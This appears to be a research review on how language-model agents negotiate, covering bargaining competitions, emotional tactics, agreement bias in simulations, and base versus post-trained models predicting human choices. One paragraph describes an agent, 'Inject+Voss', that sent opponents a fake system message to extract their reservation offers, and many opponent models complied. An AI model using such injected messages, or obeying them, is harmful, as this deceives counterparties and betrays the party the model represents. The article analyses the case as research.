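A different model, GPT-4.5, rated how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics), each on a scale from 0 to 100. Warm agents reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, which involved several issues, they also earned more points overall. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more.

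These findings are compatible because an agent that failed to reach a deal received only 500 points in the negotiations over several issues, where the maximum was 3,500. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90% of the time and earns 1,800 points per deal, while a cold agent reaches a deal 60% of the time and earns 2,200. Their average scores are:

- warm: 0.90 × 1,800 + 0.10 × 500 = 1,670
- cold: 0.60 × 2,200 + 0.40 × 500 = 1,520

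Warm agents earned less per deal, which suggests but does not prove that they conceded more. A warm agent may reach deals on poor terms with difficult opponents who would have walked away from a cold one. Those deals would lower its average even if it did as well as the cold agent against every opponent with whom both reached a deal. Comparing warm and cold agents against the same opponents, starting from the same offers, would avoid this problem.

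In the same competition, models did not always give in to pressure. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it. Agents with high deal rates also failed to agree at times. The overall winner had one of the highest rates in the competition and reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations.

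Another agent, "Inject+Voss", exploited the way models respond to instructions by sending its opponents a fake system message. In the message, it asked them to list three offers, from their opening price to their best and final one. It promised that the sender would not see the answers. Many opponents complied, and the agent claimed more value than any other. A person would probably have recognised the trick. The agent's message occupied the user's position, and the models that complied also treated it as an instruction with authority over the negotiation.

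### Why the competition is not evidence about people

The competition's results resemble what negotiation researchers have found in people, but the agents may still be poor substitutes for human negotiators, because GPT-4o mini played both sides of every negotiation. If training on human approval taught the model to respond well to friendly language, warm prompts would produce more deals whether or not people respond the same way.

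The prompts also reflected motives unlike those of ordinary negotiators. Contestants knew that the judges would score an agent on its earnings, the impression it left on its counterpart, and how quickly it reached agreement. Contestants also chose how warm to make their prompts, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully contestants wrote them.

At the time of an early version of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper, 259 people had taken part in 1,550 negotiations against the agents. People's ratings of their counterparts correlated with those given by agents (r = 0.54), which suggests that the two groups form similar impressions but does not show that they would make similar concessions. In the MIT Sloan release, Vaccaro cautions that the tactics that work on AI agents differ from those that work on people.

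### Opponents who plead or press

Experiments that give agents emotions come closer to testing whether an opponent's manner changes binding offers. *EvoEmo* (2025) found that simulated buyers who stayed angry or disgusted often got lower prices from simulated sellers than buyers without an assigned emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It conceded little to buyers with a fixed emotion, but was still vulnerable to buyers whose changing emotions the researchers had optimised. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, which used GPT-4 and other models of that generation, a model could substantially raise its chance of beating another by pretending to be desperate or acting aggressively.

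Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Deal Me Maybe*. They had five models each play both buyer and seller for 350 products, and assigned each side one of six emotional states, including a neutral one. The table shows averages for four of the buyer's states. The discount is the reduction from the retail price in successful sales.

| Buyer's emotion | Ended in a deal | Discount | Rounds |
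|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 28.9% | 10.1% | 13.6 |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% | 10.6 |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 17.4% | 13.9 |
| Angry | 0.4% | 0.0% | 6.1 |

The design partly explains the low deal rates. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was only 80% of the seller's cost, so no deal was possible without breaking the instructions. In the other half, the budget was 20% above the retail price. Even if every deal came from that half, neutral buyers failed to reach a deal in about 69% of the negotiations where one was possible, which looks more like stubbornness than agreeable bias.

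Sellers lowered their prices about three times as much per round for angry buyers as for happy ones. Part of the difference arose because talks with angry buyers were shorter, and the same total reduction is larger per round over six rounds than over fourteen. The concessions also rarely helped angry buyers, who almost always ended without a deal. Another model classified the buyer's status after each reply as accepted, refused or still bargaining, and it may have ended some talks by misclassifying an angry counteroffer as a refusal.

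These experiments show that a simulated opponent's manner can affect real offers. They do not show that models yield more than people, because they compare models only with other models. Luca and colleagues cite a long line of research showing that emotions also influence human negotiators, so conceding to an angry buyer may be realistic. But *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) includes an example in which a simulated buyer instead dismisses an emotional appeal as a tactic and responds with a low offer.

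Flattery has received less attention than anger, and none of the six emotional states in *Deal Me Maybe* tests it. Sycophancy research suggests that flattery would change what a model says more than what it pays, but the existing bargaining experiments can't confirm this, because an agent with an assigned emotion changes its offers as well as its tone. A better-controlled experiment would use a scripted seller who makes the same offers in the same order, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with flattery or a plea about unpaid rent. Both people and models would bargain with this seller, and the researcher would record only their counteroffers and acceptances.

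## What the bias does to simulated fairness and agreement

A model that concedes slightly too readily can distort a whole negotiation much more than a single exchange, because a negotiation offers many chances to concede. How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to learn from the simulation.

### How a small bias grows over rounds

Suppose that one party makes an offer in each round, and the other accepts it with probability p regardless of what happened before. The chance of agreement within n rounds is

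1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, as an illustration, that people accept an offer with probability 0.25 in each round and simulated bargainers accept with probability 0.45. Over four rounds, people reach agreement 68% of the time and simulated bargainers 91% of the time. The simulation's impasse rate is therefore 9% instead of 32%, less than a third of what it should be.

Longer negotiations make the bias harder to see in the agreement rate but worse in the impasse rate. After ten rounds, the agreement rates would look similar, at 94% for people and 99.7% for the simulation, but people would fail to agree about 22 times as often.

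Real acceptances are not independent, partly because some pairs are much harder to reconcile than others. Suppose half the pairs have a 0.05 chance of agreeing in each round and the other half have a 0.45 chance. The average is still 0.25, but only 55% of pairs now agree within four rounds, because most of the difficult pairs do not reach a deal in that time. A simulation in which every pair is average would therefore produce too much agreement even if its average acceptance rate were correct.

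Models tend to behave like average people. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half checked how much the simulated behaviour varied. Most of those that checked found less variety than among people. In a number-guessing game, for example, GPT-4 chose the numbers people choose most often, but chose the rarer ones far less often than people do. In a negotiation, the unusual people whom models underrepresent may be the ones who walk away.

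There is little direct evidence that models converge further as they talk longer. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports on debates between copies of a small Llama model that had no instructions to seek consensus. Their final positions scored 0.880 for similarity of meaning after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. The increase is small, and two opposed statements about the same subject can also score as similar.

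### Models that bargain with themselves

Self-play increases the distortion because a generous proposer meets a compliant responder. Suppose that human responders accept 25% of human offers in each round. If either more generous offers or a more compliant responder would raise that rate to 35%, and both together to 45%, then the chance of agreement within four rounds rises from 68% to 82% with one biased party and to 91% with two. Testing the model against people would show only part of the distortion that appears when it plays both sides.

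The chip-trading game had both lopsided offers and ready acceptance, but Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o's groups gained about as much in total as groups of people did.

Self-play can also make outcomes look less fair than they would be between different bargainers. In the supply-chain negotiations that Liang and Xu ran, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 91% of the profit as a buyer when the seller was a copy of itself, but only 61% when the seller was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen was a weak seller against every opponent, so in self-play the Qwen buyer benefited.

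Gemini's buyers took 54% from copies of Gemini and 79% from Qwen. The nearly even split in self-play was therefore a poor predictor of how Gemini would do against a different model.

### Errors of level and errors of comparison

A simulation makes an error of level when a result, such as the agreement rate, is too high or too low. It makes an error of comparison when it gets the difference between two situations wrong. A government choosing between two sets of rules for wage talks may be able to tolerate an error of level, since it mainly needs to know which rules lead to more agreement.

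Suppose people would agree in 50% of talks under the first rules and 60% under the second. A simulation that adds 20 percentage points to both gives 70% and 80%, and the government still makes the right choice. But if the bias is 35 points under the first rules and 20 under the second, the simulation gives 85% and 80%, and the government chooses the wrong rules.

Even a constant bias can make two policies harder to tell apart. If people accept each offer with probability 0.25 under one policy and 0.35 under another, 68% and 82% of negotiations reach agreement within four rounds. Adding 0.20 to both probabilities raises those rates to 91% and 96%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 14 points to 5, and a researcher who ran each simulation a hundred times would often fail to detect it.

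Liang and Xu's results suggest that the error can vary with bargaining power, with weak buyers getting more than the theory predicts and strong buyers getting less. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the models' buyers received 40% of the profit, compared with about 13% in the theoretical benchmark. When the buyer was much more patient, the models' buyers received 71%, compared with 91% in the benchmark.

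Averaging over the two situations almost hides the errors, because the buyer's average share is 52% in theory and 56% in the simulations. But switching from one situation to the other changes the buyer's share by 78 points in theory and only 31 in the simulations. If people behaved as the theory predicts, a researcher relying on the simulations could greatly underestimate the effect of a policy that strengthens one side.

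Shah and colleagues concluded that people adapted smoothly to the situation, while models settled on fixed points regardless of their leverage. A simulation in which leverage has no effect is no use for ranking policies that work by changing leverage, such as free legal advice for tenants.

The error can also depend on how much a buyer values the item. In an experiment in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, some GPT-4 buyers were willing to pay about ten times the seller's cost. These buyers responded to the seller's opening price with a higher offer 41% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers. GPT-4 is an old model, but the example shows why a correction that works for one set of reservation values may fail for another.

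The effect of who can talk to whom may disappear in simulations. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) cites earlier research in which changing the network of connections between players in the prisoner's dilemma did not affect cooperation among language models as it typically does among people. A researcher using such models to compare ways of organising a negotiation might wrongly conclude that the organisation makes no difference.

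Human data can correct some of these errors. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a mixed-subjects design, which combines human observations with model predictions without treating the two as interchangeable. In a simple version, a researcher simulates many negotiations, runs a few of the same ones with people, and subtracts the average difference between the model's and people's results in those matched cases from the overall simulated average. Suppose 90% of 1,000 simulated negotiations end in agreement. If the rate in fifty matched cases is 88% for the model and 60% for people, the corrected estimate is 90 − 28 = 62%. When the bias differs between policies, the researcher needs human data for each policy.

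### What simulated parties would agree to

Some negotiations can't be run with people, so a simulated agreement has to stand in for the human one. This matters for contractualism, a family of theories that justify norms by appealing to what people would agree to under suitable conditions.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that AI systems follow norms people would hypothetically agree to, in the spirit of virtual bargaining, partly because actual negotiation takes far more resources. It also acknowledges that people with different interests may fail to agree. A simulation with overly agreeable bargainers would hide this problem.

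Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system should approximate ideal agreements using whichever method is worth the resources it uses. An existing rule may be enough for a familiar problem, while an unusual one with high stakes may justify simulating a negotiation. They require an agreement to leave each party better off, in expectation, than that party's best alternative, and not to rest on deception, manipulation or coercion.

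They measure the mutual benefit of an arrangement x by extending the Nash product to any number of parties:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is what party i gains compared with not cooperating. The system should choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the method's own cost. It also has to check each gain separately, because two negative gains multiply to a positive number.

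Suppose a bar wants to play late music, which the current rules forbid. The bar needs at least 4 nights a month to make the music worthwhile. A neighbour would accept up to 8 in return for soundproofing, so both would accept any number from 4 to 8. If each extra night raises the bar's utility by 1 and lowers the neighbour's by 1, the Nash product for n nights is (n − 4) × (8 − n), which is highest at 6.

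If the simulated neighbour would tolerate 10 nights, the acceptable range becomes 4 to 10 and the best bargain moves to 7. If the simulated bar is also too accommodating and would settle for 2 nights, the range becomes 2 to 10 and the best bargain returns to 6. The recommended compromise is then correct, but the simulation treats 2, 3, 9 and 10 nights as acceptable, when the real bar would reject 2 and 3 and the real neighbour would reject 9 and 10.

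The bias can even produce a simulated agreement where the real parties could not agree. If the real bar needed at least 9 nights, no number would satisfy both sides. But if the simulation made each side two nights more flexible, as before, both would accept anything from 7 to 10.

The error grows with the number of parties who must consent. If each of five parties independently objects to a proposed norm 20% of the time, all five accept it 33% of the time. If the simulation halves each party's objection rate, that figure rises to 59%.

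Weaker parties have the most to lose when a simulation leaves out objections. A tenant with little money may have nothing to offer the landlord in return for better terms, so refusing a worse lease may be the tenant's only protection. If the simulated tenant gives in, the researcher could wrongly report that the real tenant would have consented. This can happen even if the simulation usually gives weak parties a large share, as Liang and Xu's did by the standard of their theory, because a party's average share does not show which deals it would refuse.

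Models rarely accept deals below their reservation value when the prompt states it clearly and the model is capable enough. The prompt in *TERMS Bench* states that paying more than the limit is worse for a buyer than making no deal. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, most loss-making contracts came from two older models without reasoning. The rate of such contracts was 36% for GPT-4o mini and 20% for Qwen2.5-14B, but 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model with reasoning.

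Software can also catch such deals. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a program that checks each message against the negotiation's rules before passing it on. It could enforce "individual rationality", the requirement that every party values the outcome at least as much as no deal. But someone would first have to specify what no deal is worth to each party. In a dispute over a norm, the model usually has to guess this from a description of the person, and the program cannot detect when that guess is too low.

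Levine and colleagues tested simulated bargaining on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner is unreachable. The correct answer was to break the rule in half of the cases, where doing so would benefit everyone, and to follow it in the other half, where breaking it would mainly benefit the rule-breaker. Models that simulated a negotiation between the affected people were almost always correct in both halves.

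This is evidence against a crude agreeable bias, since a model that predicted everyone would consent to everything would have failed half the cases. However, Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, so the test does not show whether the people affected would consent. The cases were also about whether to break a rule, so they do not measure how bad a deal a simulated party would accept.

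They also suggest having AI debaters represent different stakeholders and asking a committee of people to accept or reject the debaters' bargains. Developers could then train models on the accepted bargains. The committee would provide some protection, but its members might approve a gracious concession that the real stakeholder would have refused to make. Training on that bargain could then pass the bias on to the next model.

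### A simulation that almost never agreed

All of these dangers assume that simulated parties agree too readily. In the negotiations that Andric simulated, they hardly agreed at all.

A regulator and four other parties negotiated in three scenarios. Two were about banks' trading, with the industry divided in one and united in the other, and the third was about electricity cuts. On each turn, one party read the last five turns and a private brief listing its goals and red lines. It then chose to support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and gave a short reason. Every prompt said that the regulator would decide any unresolved issues after the fifteenth turn.

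A fixed rule classified each negotiation by its last ten turns:

- It was a compromise if at least 30% of the moves were concessions and at least two parties had made them.
- It was a consensus if at least 80% of the moves were support or concessions, including every move in the final round.
- Otherwise, unless a party had walked out, the regulator decided and the negotiation counted as ending without agreement.

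Andric ran the models under three conditions: in their ordinary form, with reasoning switched on, and with a private notebook. The notebook had headings for the party's own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, an assessment of the opponents, and the open issues. The model rewrote its notes every turn. The table gives the number of negotiations that ended in agreement, out of 45 for each model and condition.

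| | Ordinary | With reasoning | With notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | no reasoning mode | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Without the notebook, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement. With it, 141 of 180 ended in agreement.

For the notebook to work, the models apparently had to write the notes about the negotiation themselves. More room to think was not enough, since Gemini still never reached agreement when Andric let it write more, think privately without headings, or keep notes under other headings. It also failed when the software gave it a ready-made summary of who had softened and how much time remained. Removing the word "concessions" from the notebook made no difference, so the word alone cannot explain the result.

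The models failed in quite different ways. GPT-5.2 with reasoning countered on every turn of every negotiation. DeepSeek with reasoning was much more flexible. In the electricity scenario, at least one party softened its position in 14 of 15 negotiations, but in the final turns of all 15, at least one party was still rejecting a core demand, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs.

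Refusing to agree might have been sensible, because leaving the decision to the regulator cost the parties nothing. To test this, Andric wrote simple programs that followed fixed bargaining strategies, and ran them through the first banking scenario without any language model:

- Hardliners, which always countered, never agreed.
- Reciprocators, which normally waited for another party to soften before conceding, also never agreed.
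- Satisficers, which gave their support after seeing enough softening, agreed in 7 of 15 negotiations.
- Gradual conceders, which became more likely to concede as the deadline approached, agreed in 14 of 15.

A gradual conceder made a concession on turn t with probability (t/15)^β, where β varied between 0.5 and 3. On turn 10, the probability is 67% if β is 1 and 30% if β is 3.

The scripted agents show that agreement was possible under these rules, but not how often people would have agreed. The gradual conceders agreed because Andric had programmed them to concede. The scenarios also assigned no payoffs, so we cannot calculate whether a party would have done better by settling or by waiting for the regulator.

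### A test that both versions fail

Andric's plausibility test rejects a simulation that ends the same way almost every time. For n identical endings, the lower 95% confidence bound on the underlying rate is

n / (n + 3.84)

This gives 80% for 15 negotiations and 97% for the 135 with reasoning. The models without the notebook therefore fail because they agree too rarely. Gemini with the notebook fails because it compromises too often. It compromised in 42 of its 45 negotiations, which implies an underlying rate of at least 82%. Andric therefore treats the notebook as proof that agreement was possible, but does not recommend it as a way to make simulations realistic.

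GPT-5.2 with the notebook reached agreement in 5 of 15 negotiations in one banking scenario and 7 of 15 in the other. The test would not reject such a mix of agreements and failures to agree, but no people took part in these negotiations, so the right mix is unknown.

The test also cannot distinguish a model that refuses to compromise from a software failure. In the first batch of electricity negotiations with GPT-5.2, every request to the model failed, and the software recorded each failure as opposition. All of these negotiations therefore appeared to end without agreement, although the model had made no moves. Andric found the fault, discarded the batch and reran it. Software faults do not explain the overall result, because even if every failed or unreadable move in the main experiment's reasoning condition had counted as a concession, at most 3 of 15 negotiations in any scenario would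 have ended in agreement.

### How the protocol sets the direction of the error

Andric's experiments and Liang and Xu's both included GPT-5.2. It always reached agreement in the supply-chain negotiations where it played against itself, but never in Andric's 90 negotiations without the notebook. The same model can therefore look extremely agreeable in one experiment and extremely stubborn in another.

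Several differences between the two protocols could explain this. Liang and Xu's protocol had two parties with numerical payoffs, a clear way to accept an offer, and no profit for either side if talks failed. Andric's had five parties with no numerical payoffs, no single move that accepted a complete deal, and a regulator to settle any remaining issues. The notebook shows that the protocol can matter even when the number of parties stays the same, but these experiments do not show how much each of the other differences contributed.

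Albayaydh and Zhao found a similar contrast with two other tasks. Their models agreed in every two-party negotiation that followed a structured protocol, and in about 97% or 93% of free-conversation negotiations, depending on the model. A three-party task succeeded only 4.2% of the time, but Albayaydh and Zhao say it failed to produce usable results, so the low rate is not clear evidence of stubbornness. An earlier analysis overstated the failure rate in free conversation because the software misread some outcomes.

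The problem extends beyond bargaining. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that about half of the prompts in its audit predetermined the outcome by constraining the agents. Its team also repeated five simulation experiments under stricter conditions, on subjects such as opinion dynamics, and the group behaviour originally reported often disappeared or reversed.

Simulated parties do not always agree too much, so telling them all to be tougher will not always correct the bias. That instruction might help in the supply-chain talks that Kirshner and colleagues studied, where models were more inclined to agree than people were. It would not help Andric's simulated regulators and banks, which reached agreement in only one of their talks without the notebook.

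## Whether base models simulate bargainers better

If assistant training makes models bargain unlike people, researchers could avoid the problem by using a base model. Two large comparisons from 2026 found that base models predicted human choices better than post-trained models, at least when the models were given a record of what had happened so far in the experiment. Neither comparison shows that post-trained models agree too readily, and in some other settings post-trained models predicted people better.

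### Ten thousand human decisions

Eilam Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, and the largest models had 72 billion parameters. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- In bargaining (1,788 decisions), which used alternating offers, the person accepted or refused the other player's proposals.
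- In negotiation (1,182 decisions), a buyer and a seller took turns naming a price. The person could accept, refuse, or end the talks by trading with an outsider, which brought no gain.
- In persuasion (3,180 decisions), the person decided in each of 20 rounds whether to buy a product on the strength of a seller's message.
- In the repeated matrix games (3,900 decisions), the person played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

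The researchers gave each model the rules and everything that had happened before a decision, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer as the next word. Suppose a model assigned 0.54 to "accept", 0.36 to "reject" and the rest to words that were not valid answers. Its predicted chance of acceptance would be 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 60%. The models did not write any messages or offers.

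For each model, the researchers then calculated the correlation between its predictions and what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, or if both models had correlations below 0.3. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons, and the base model won 213 of them.

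| | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |

Base models also won 380 of the full 480 comparisons, so the exclusions do not explain the result. The wording of the prompt does not explain it either, because base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the models were prompted to predict what a participant had decided, which is the task of a simulated bargainer. Base models still had an advantage when the models were given a persona.

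The advantage was greater among larger models. In bargaining, the median gap between the two correlations was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

According to the paper's significance test, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ if the two kinds of model were equally good. This overstates the certainty. The test treats the comparisons as independent, but all the models predicted the same decisions, and many are closely related, with Qwen models making up 32 of the 120 pairs. Still, the advantage appeared across all 23 model families, so it is unlikely to come from one developer's methods.

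### The first round and the later ones

The result reversed when the models had no history to read. Shapira and colleagues analysed the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion separately, and added two sets of one-time human decisions: 2,416 matrix games and 1,001 choices between two lotteries.

| | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
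| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The first-round advantage of post-trained models is clear only in bargaining. The margins in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be chance.

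The table gives the correlations for four pairs to show how large the differences could be. The base model's correlation is before the arrow and the post-trained model's is after it.

| | Bargaining | Negotiation | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → −0.03 | 0.35 → −0.02 | 0.19 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.38 → 0.04 | 0.46 → 0.69 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.39 → 0.04 | 0.23 → −0.01 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
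| Olmo 3 32B | 0.44 → −0.14 | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.65 → 0.68 |

These post-trained models' predictions were almost unrelated to which bargaining offers people accepted. The same models predicted choices between lotteries well, so assistant training had not made them bad at predicting choices in general.

Even the base models predicted bargaining only moderately well, and none reached a correlation of 0.5. A perfect model would also fall short of 1, because people are partly unpredictable. If the chance of acceptance varied evenly from 0 to 1 across offers, a model that predicted every chance exactly would have a correlation of about 0.58.

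Shapira and colleagues think history matters because people in long games reciprocate, retaliate and build reputations, and raters may not approve of all these behaviours. When people make a single decision, they stay closer to standard theory, and post-trained models predict their choices well.

The base models' advantage may instead come from their skill at continuing patterns in a text, since a transcript contains the person's own earlier choices. Someone who has refused five offers may just be stubborn, and a model could predict a sixth refusal without understanding retaliation. This could also explain why the base models lost their advantage in the first round, when there was no pattern to continue. A useful benchmark would be a simple formula that predicts each choice from the person's previous choices and the round number. If the formula did as well as the base models, their success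 would be little evidence that they understand bargaining.

### What a correlation cannot show

The comparison uses correlation, so it does not show whether post-trained models predict too much agreement. A correlation measures whether a model gives higher probabilities to the offers that people accepted than to the ones they refused. It stays the same if every prediction rises by the same amount, or if all the differences between predictions shrink by the same factor.

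Suppose a person accepts two offers and refuses two others, and three models predict the chance of each acceptance:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer (accepted) | 70% | 95% | 94% |
| Second offer (accepted) | 60% | 85% | 93% |
| Third offer (refused) | 40% | 65% | 91% |
| Fourth offer (refused) | 30% | 55% | 90% |
| Average prediction | 50% | 75% | 92% |

All three models have a correlation of 0.95 with what the person did. Model A also gets the acceptance rate right, but a simulation using Model C would produce hardly any refusals. A base model could therefore win a comparison based on correlation and still be far too agreeable.

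A correlation near zero is just as ambiguous. It means that a model's predictions had almost no relation to which offers people accepted, but the model could have predicted that people would accept nearly every offer or that they would refuse nearly every offer.

Shapira and colleagues do not compare the average predicted acceptance rate with the actual one, so it is unknown whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. They could make this comparison with the predictions they already have. It would help to do so separately for each round and offer size. For example, an agreeable model might predict that people will give in as talks drag on, when those who have refused several times tend to be the hardest to satisfy.

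In the bargaining and negotiation games, the test also measured only how well the models predicted people's responses to offers, not the offers people made. The lopsided proposals that GPT-4o made in the chip-trading game therefore would not have affected its score.

### People who bargained with models

The human choices that Shapira and colleagues used came from games against artificial opponents, not other people. The bargaining, negotiation and persuasion data come from *GLEE* (2024), an earlier benchmark in which each participant played against a language model. The interface gave the model an ordinary name, such as Alice, and did not reveal what it was. In the matrix games, every participant faced an artificial agent and knew this was possible.

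People who did not know they were bargaining with a model would probably have used their normal judgement. But if the model's offers and arguments were unusually generous or oddly worded, they may have made different decisions than they would have against a human opponent. The data are a fair test of which model better predicts these particular people, but a weaker guide to talks between two people, which is what most researchers want to simulate.

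*GLEE* also compared how much people and models earned. In bargaining, people earned more than the models in Alice's role and considerably less in Bob's. In negotiation, people earned less than any of the models. These results do not fit the simple view that people bargain harder than models. They also do not show that people were more agreeable, because low earnings can come from accepting bad deals or from refusing good ones.

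### Two meanings of "normative"

Shapira and colleagues attribute a "normative bias" to post-trained models, using "normative" for two different standards. One is social approval, which favours fair and cooperative behaviour. The other is standard game theory, which assumes that each player does the best they can for themselves.

For the one-shot games, the researchers used each game's Nash equilibrium as the standard. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, compared with an average of 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'.

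In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players defect at the Nash equilibrium. If post-trained models were closer to the equilibrium here too, they predicted more defection than base models did, which is the opposite of prosocial bias. Shapira and colleagues report closeness to the equilibrium only for all the games combined, so we cannot tell whether this happened. But their evidence that post-trained models are "normative" does not show that these models predict kindness.

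The two standards also conflict in bargaining. If a responder must accept $20 out of $100 or end the talks with nothing, then under standard theory, the responder should accept, but a norm of fairness could justify refusing. A model that predicts too many acceptances of small offers may be agreeable, or may have learned the textbook solution. The same two explanations apply to GPT-4's willingness to accept $1 in the ultimatum game.

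A researcher could separate these explanations by including offers that a selfish player should refuse, such as a price above the buyer's limit. A model that follows the theory would predict refusal, but an agreeable model would still tend to predict acceptance.

The results for one-shot games need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper reports that post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons there, but its results for individual pairs show correlations close to zero for both kinds of model, with none above 0.16. The rule used for the repeated games would have excluded every one of those pairs as too inaccurate. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The lottery results do not have this problem, and both they and the first-round bargaining results support the idea that post-trained models do better without a history.

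### Twenty-six million responses

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and every choice.

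The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to what the person actually did. For a response that the model gave probability p, the score is

−ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm and lower scores are better. If the model gave the response a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.22; if it gave the response only 0.1, the score is 2.30. The researchers averaged the scores over many responses.

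Unlike a correlation, this measure penalises a model that overpredicts agreement. If people accept half of all offers, a model that always predicts a 50% chance of acceptance scores 0.69 on average, while one that always predicts 90% scores 1.20. But the measure does not show the direction of the error, because a model that always predicts 10% would also score 1.20.

Post-trained models matched people less closely than their base models did in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values. The average effect was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

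These effects are consistent but small, as researchers conventionally call even 0.2 small. They are averages over many kinds of experiment, so the effect on bargaining could be larger or smaller. A small difference in each response could also matter over a long negotiation.

The gap between base and instruction-trained models grew with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period. The latest post-trained model may therefore not be a better substitute for people than an earlier one, although this trend comes from a single developer.

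Binz and colleagues also counted how often each model's most likely answer matched the person's choice, and post-trained models did worse on this measure too. Overconfidence could explain their worse scores for predicted probabilities, but not this result. If someone chooses an option 70% of the time, a model that gives it a 99% probability is too certain, but its top answer is still the person's most common choice. So post-training reduced the variety of the models' answers and also changed which answers they rated most likely.

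The researchers gave all the models plain text in the main comparison because even the post-trained models did better with it, so the chat format was not responsible either.

### How much of this concerns bargaining

Very little of Psych-201 is known to concern bargaining. Binz and colleagues list about 110 studies that were new to the dataset. They label seven as economic games, including a public goods game and repeated two-player games, but describe none of the seven as bargaining. The rest cover subjects such as memory, word meanings and learning from rewards. The list leaves out the studies from Psych-101, an older collection that is also part of the dataset.

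Post-training had its worst effects in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then removes them. If this also happens in bargaining, a simulated bargainer might become too rational, which is a different fault from being too nice.

The two comparisons are also not fully independent, because both use the repeated games that Akata and colleagues ran with 195 people and the same collection of one-shot matrix games. Most of the data in Psych-201, however, comes from elsewhere.

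The findings on choices under risk seem to conflict. Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted choices between lotteries better than base models did. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made the fit worse in every domain, and their dataset, Psych-201, includes many experiments on risky choice. One likely reason for the difference is that the Psych-201 transcripts include the person's earlier choices, while the lottery test asked about each problem separately. If so, both findings fit the view that base models have an advantage when they can read how a person has behaved so far.

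The measures may also have contributed, because a model that ranks the lotteries correctly but is far too certain would have a high correlation and a poor score on Psych-201.

### Evidence that training helps

Earlier research found that training on human feedback made language models more like people. *CogBench* (2024) tested 35 models on seven experiments from cognitive psychology and concluded that RLHF brought them closer to human behaviour. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* also found that human feedback had this effect.

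Researchers disagree partly because they define "human-like" differently. On tasks that people do well, a model can become more human-like just by becoming more competent.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), players could press four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time while the others showed red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, they had to say which button was different. People chose correctly in about 61% of games, and the best possible strategy would have identified the button in 68%.

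Extended reasoning greatly improved how models used the evidence they had collected, and slightly improved which buttons they chose to press. Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of the players' memory and decision rules, and found that reasoning made the language models' strategies more human-like.

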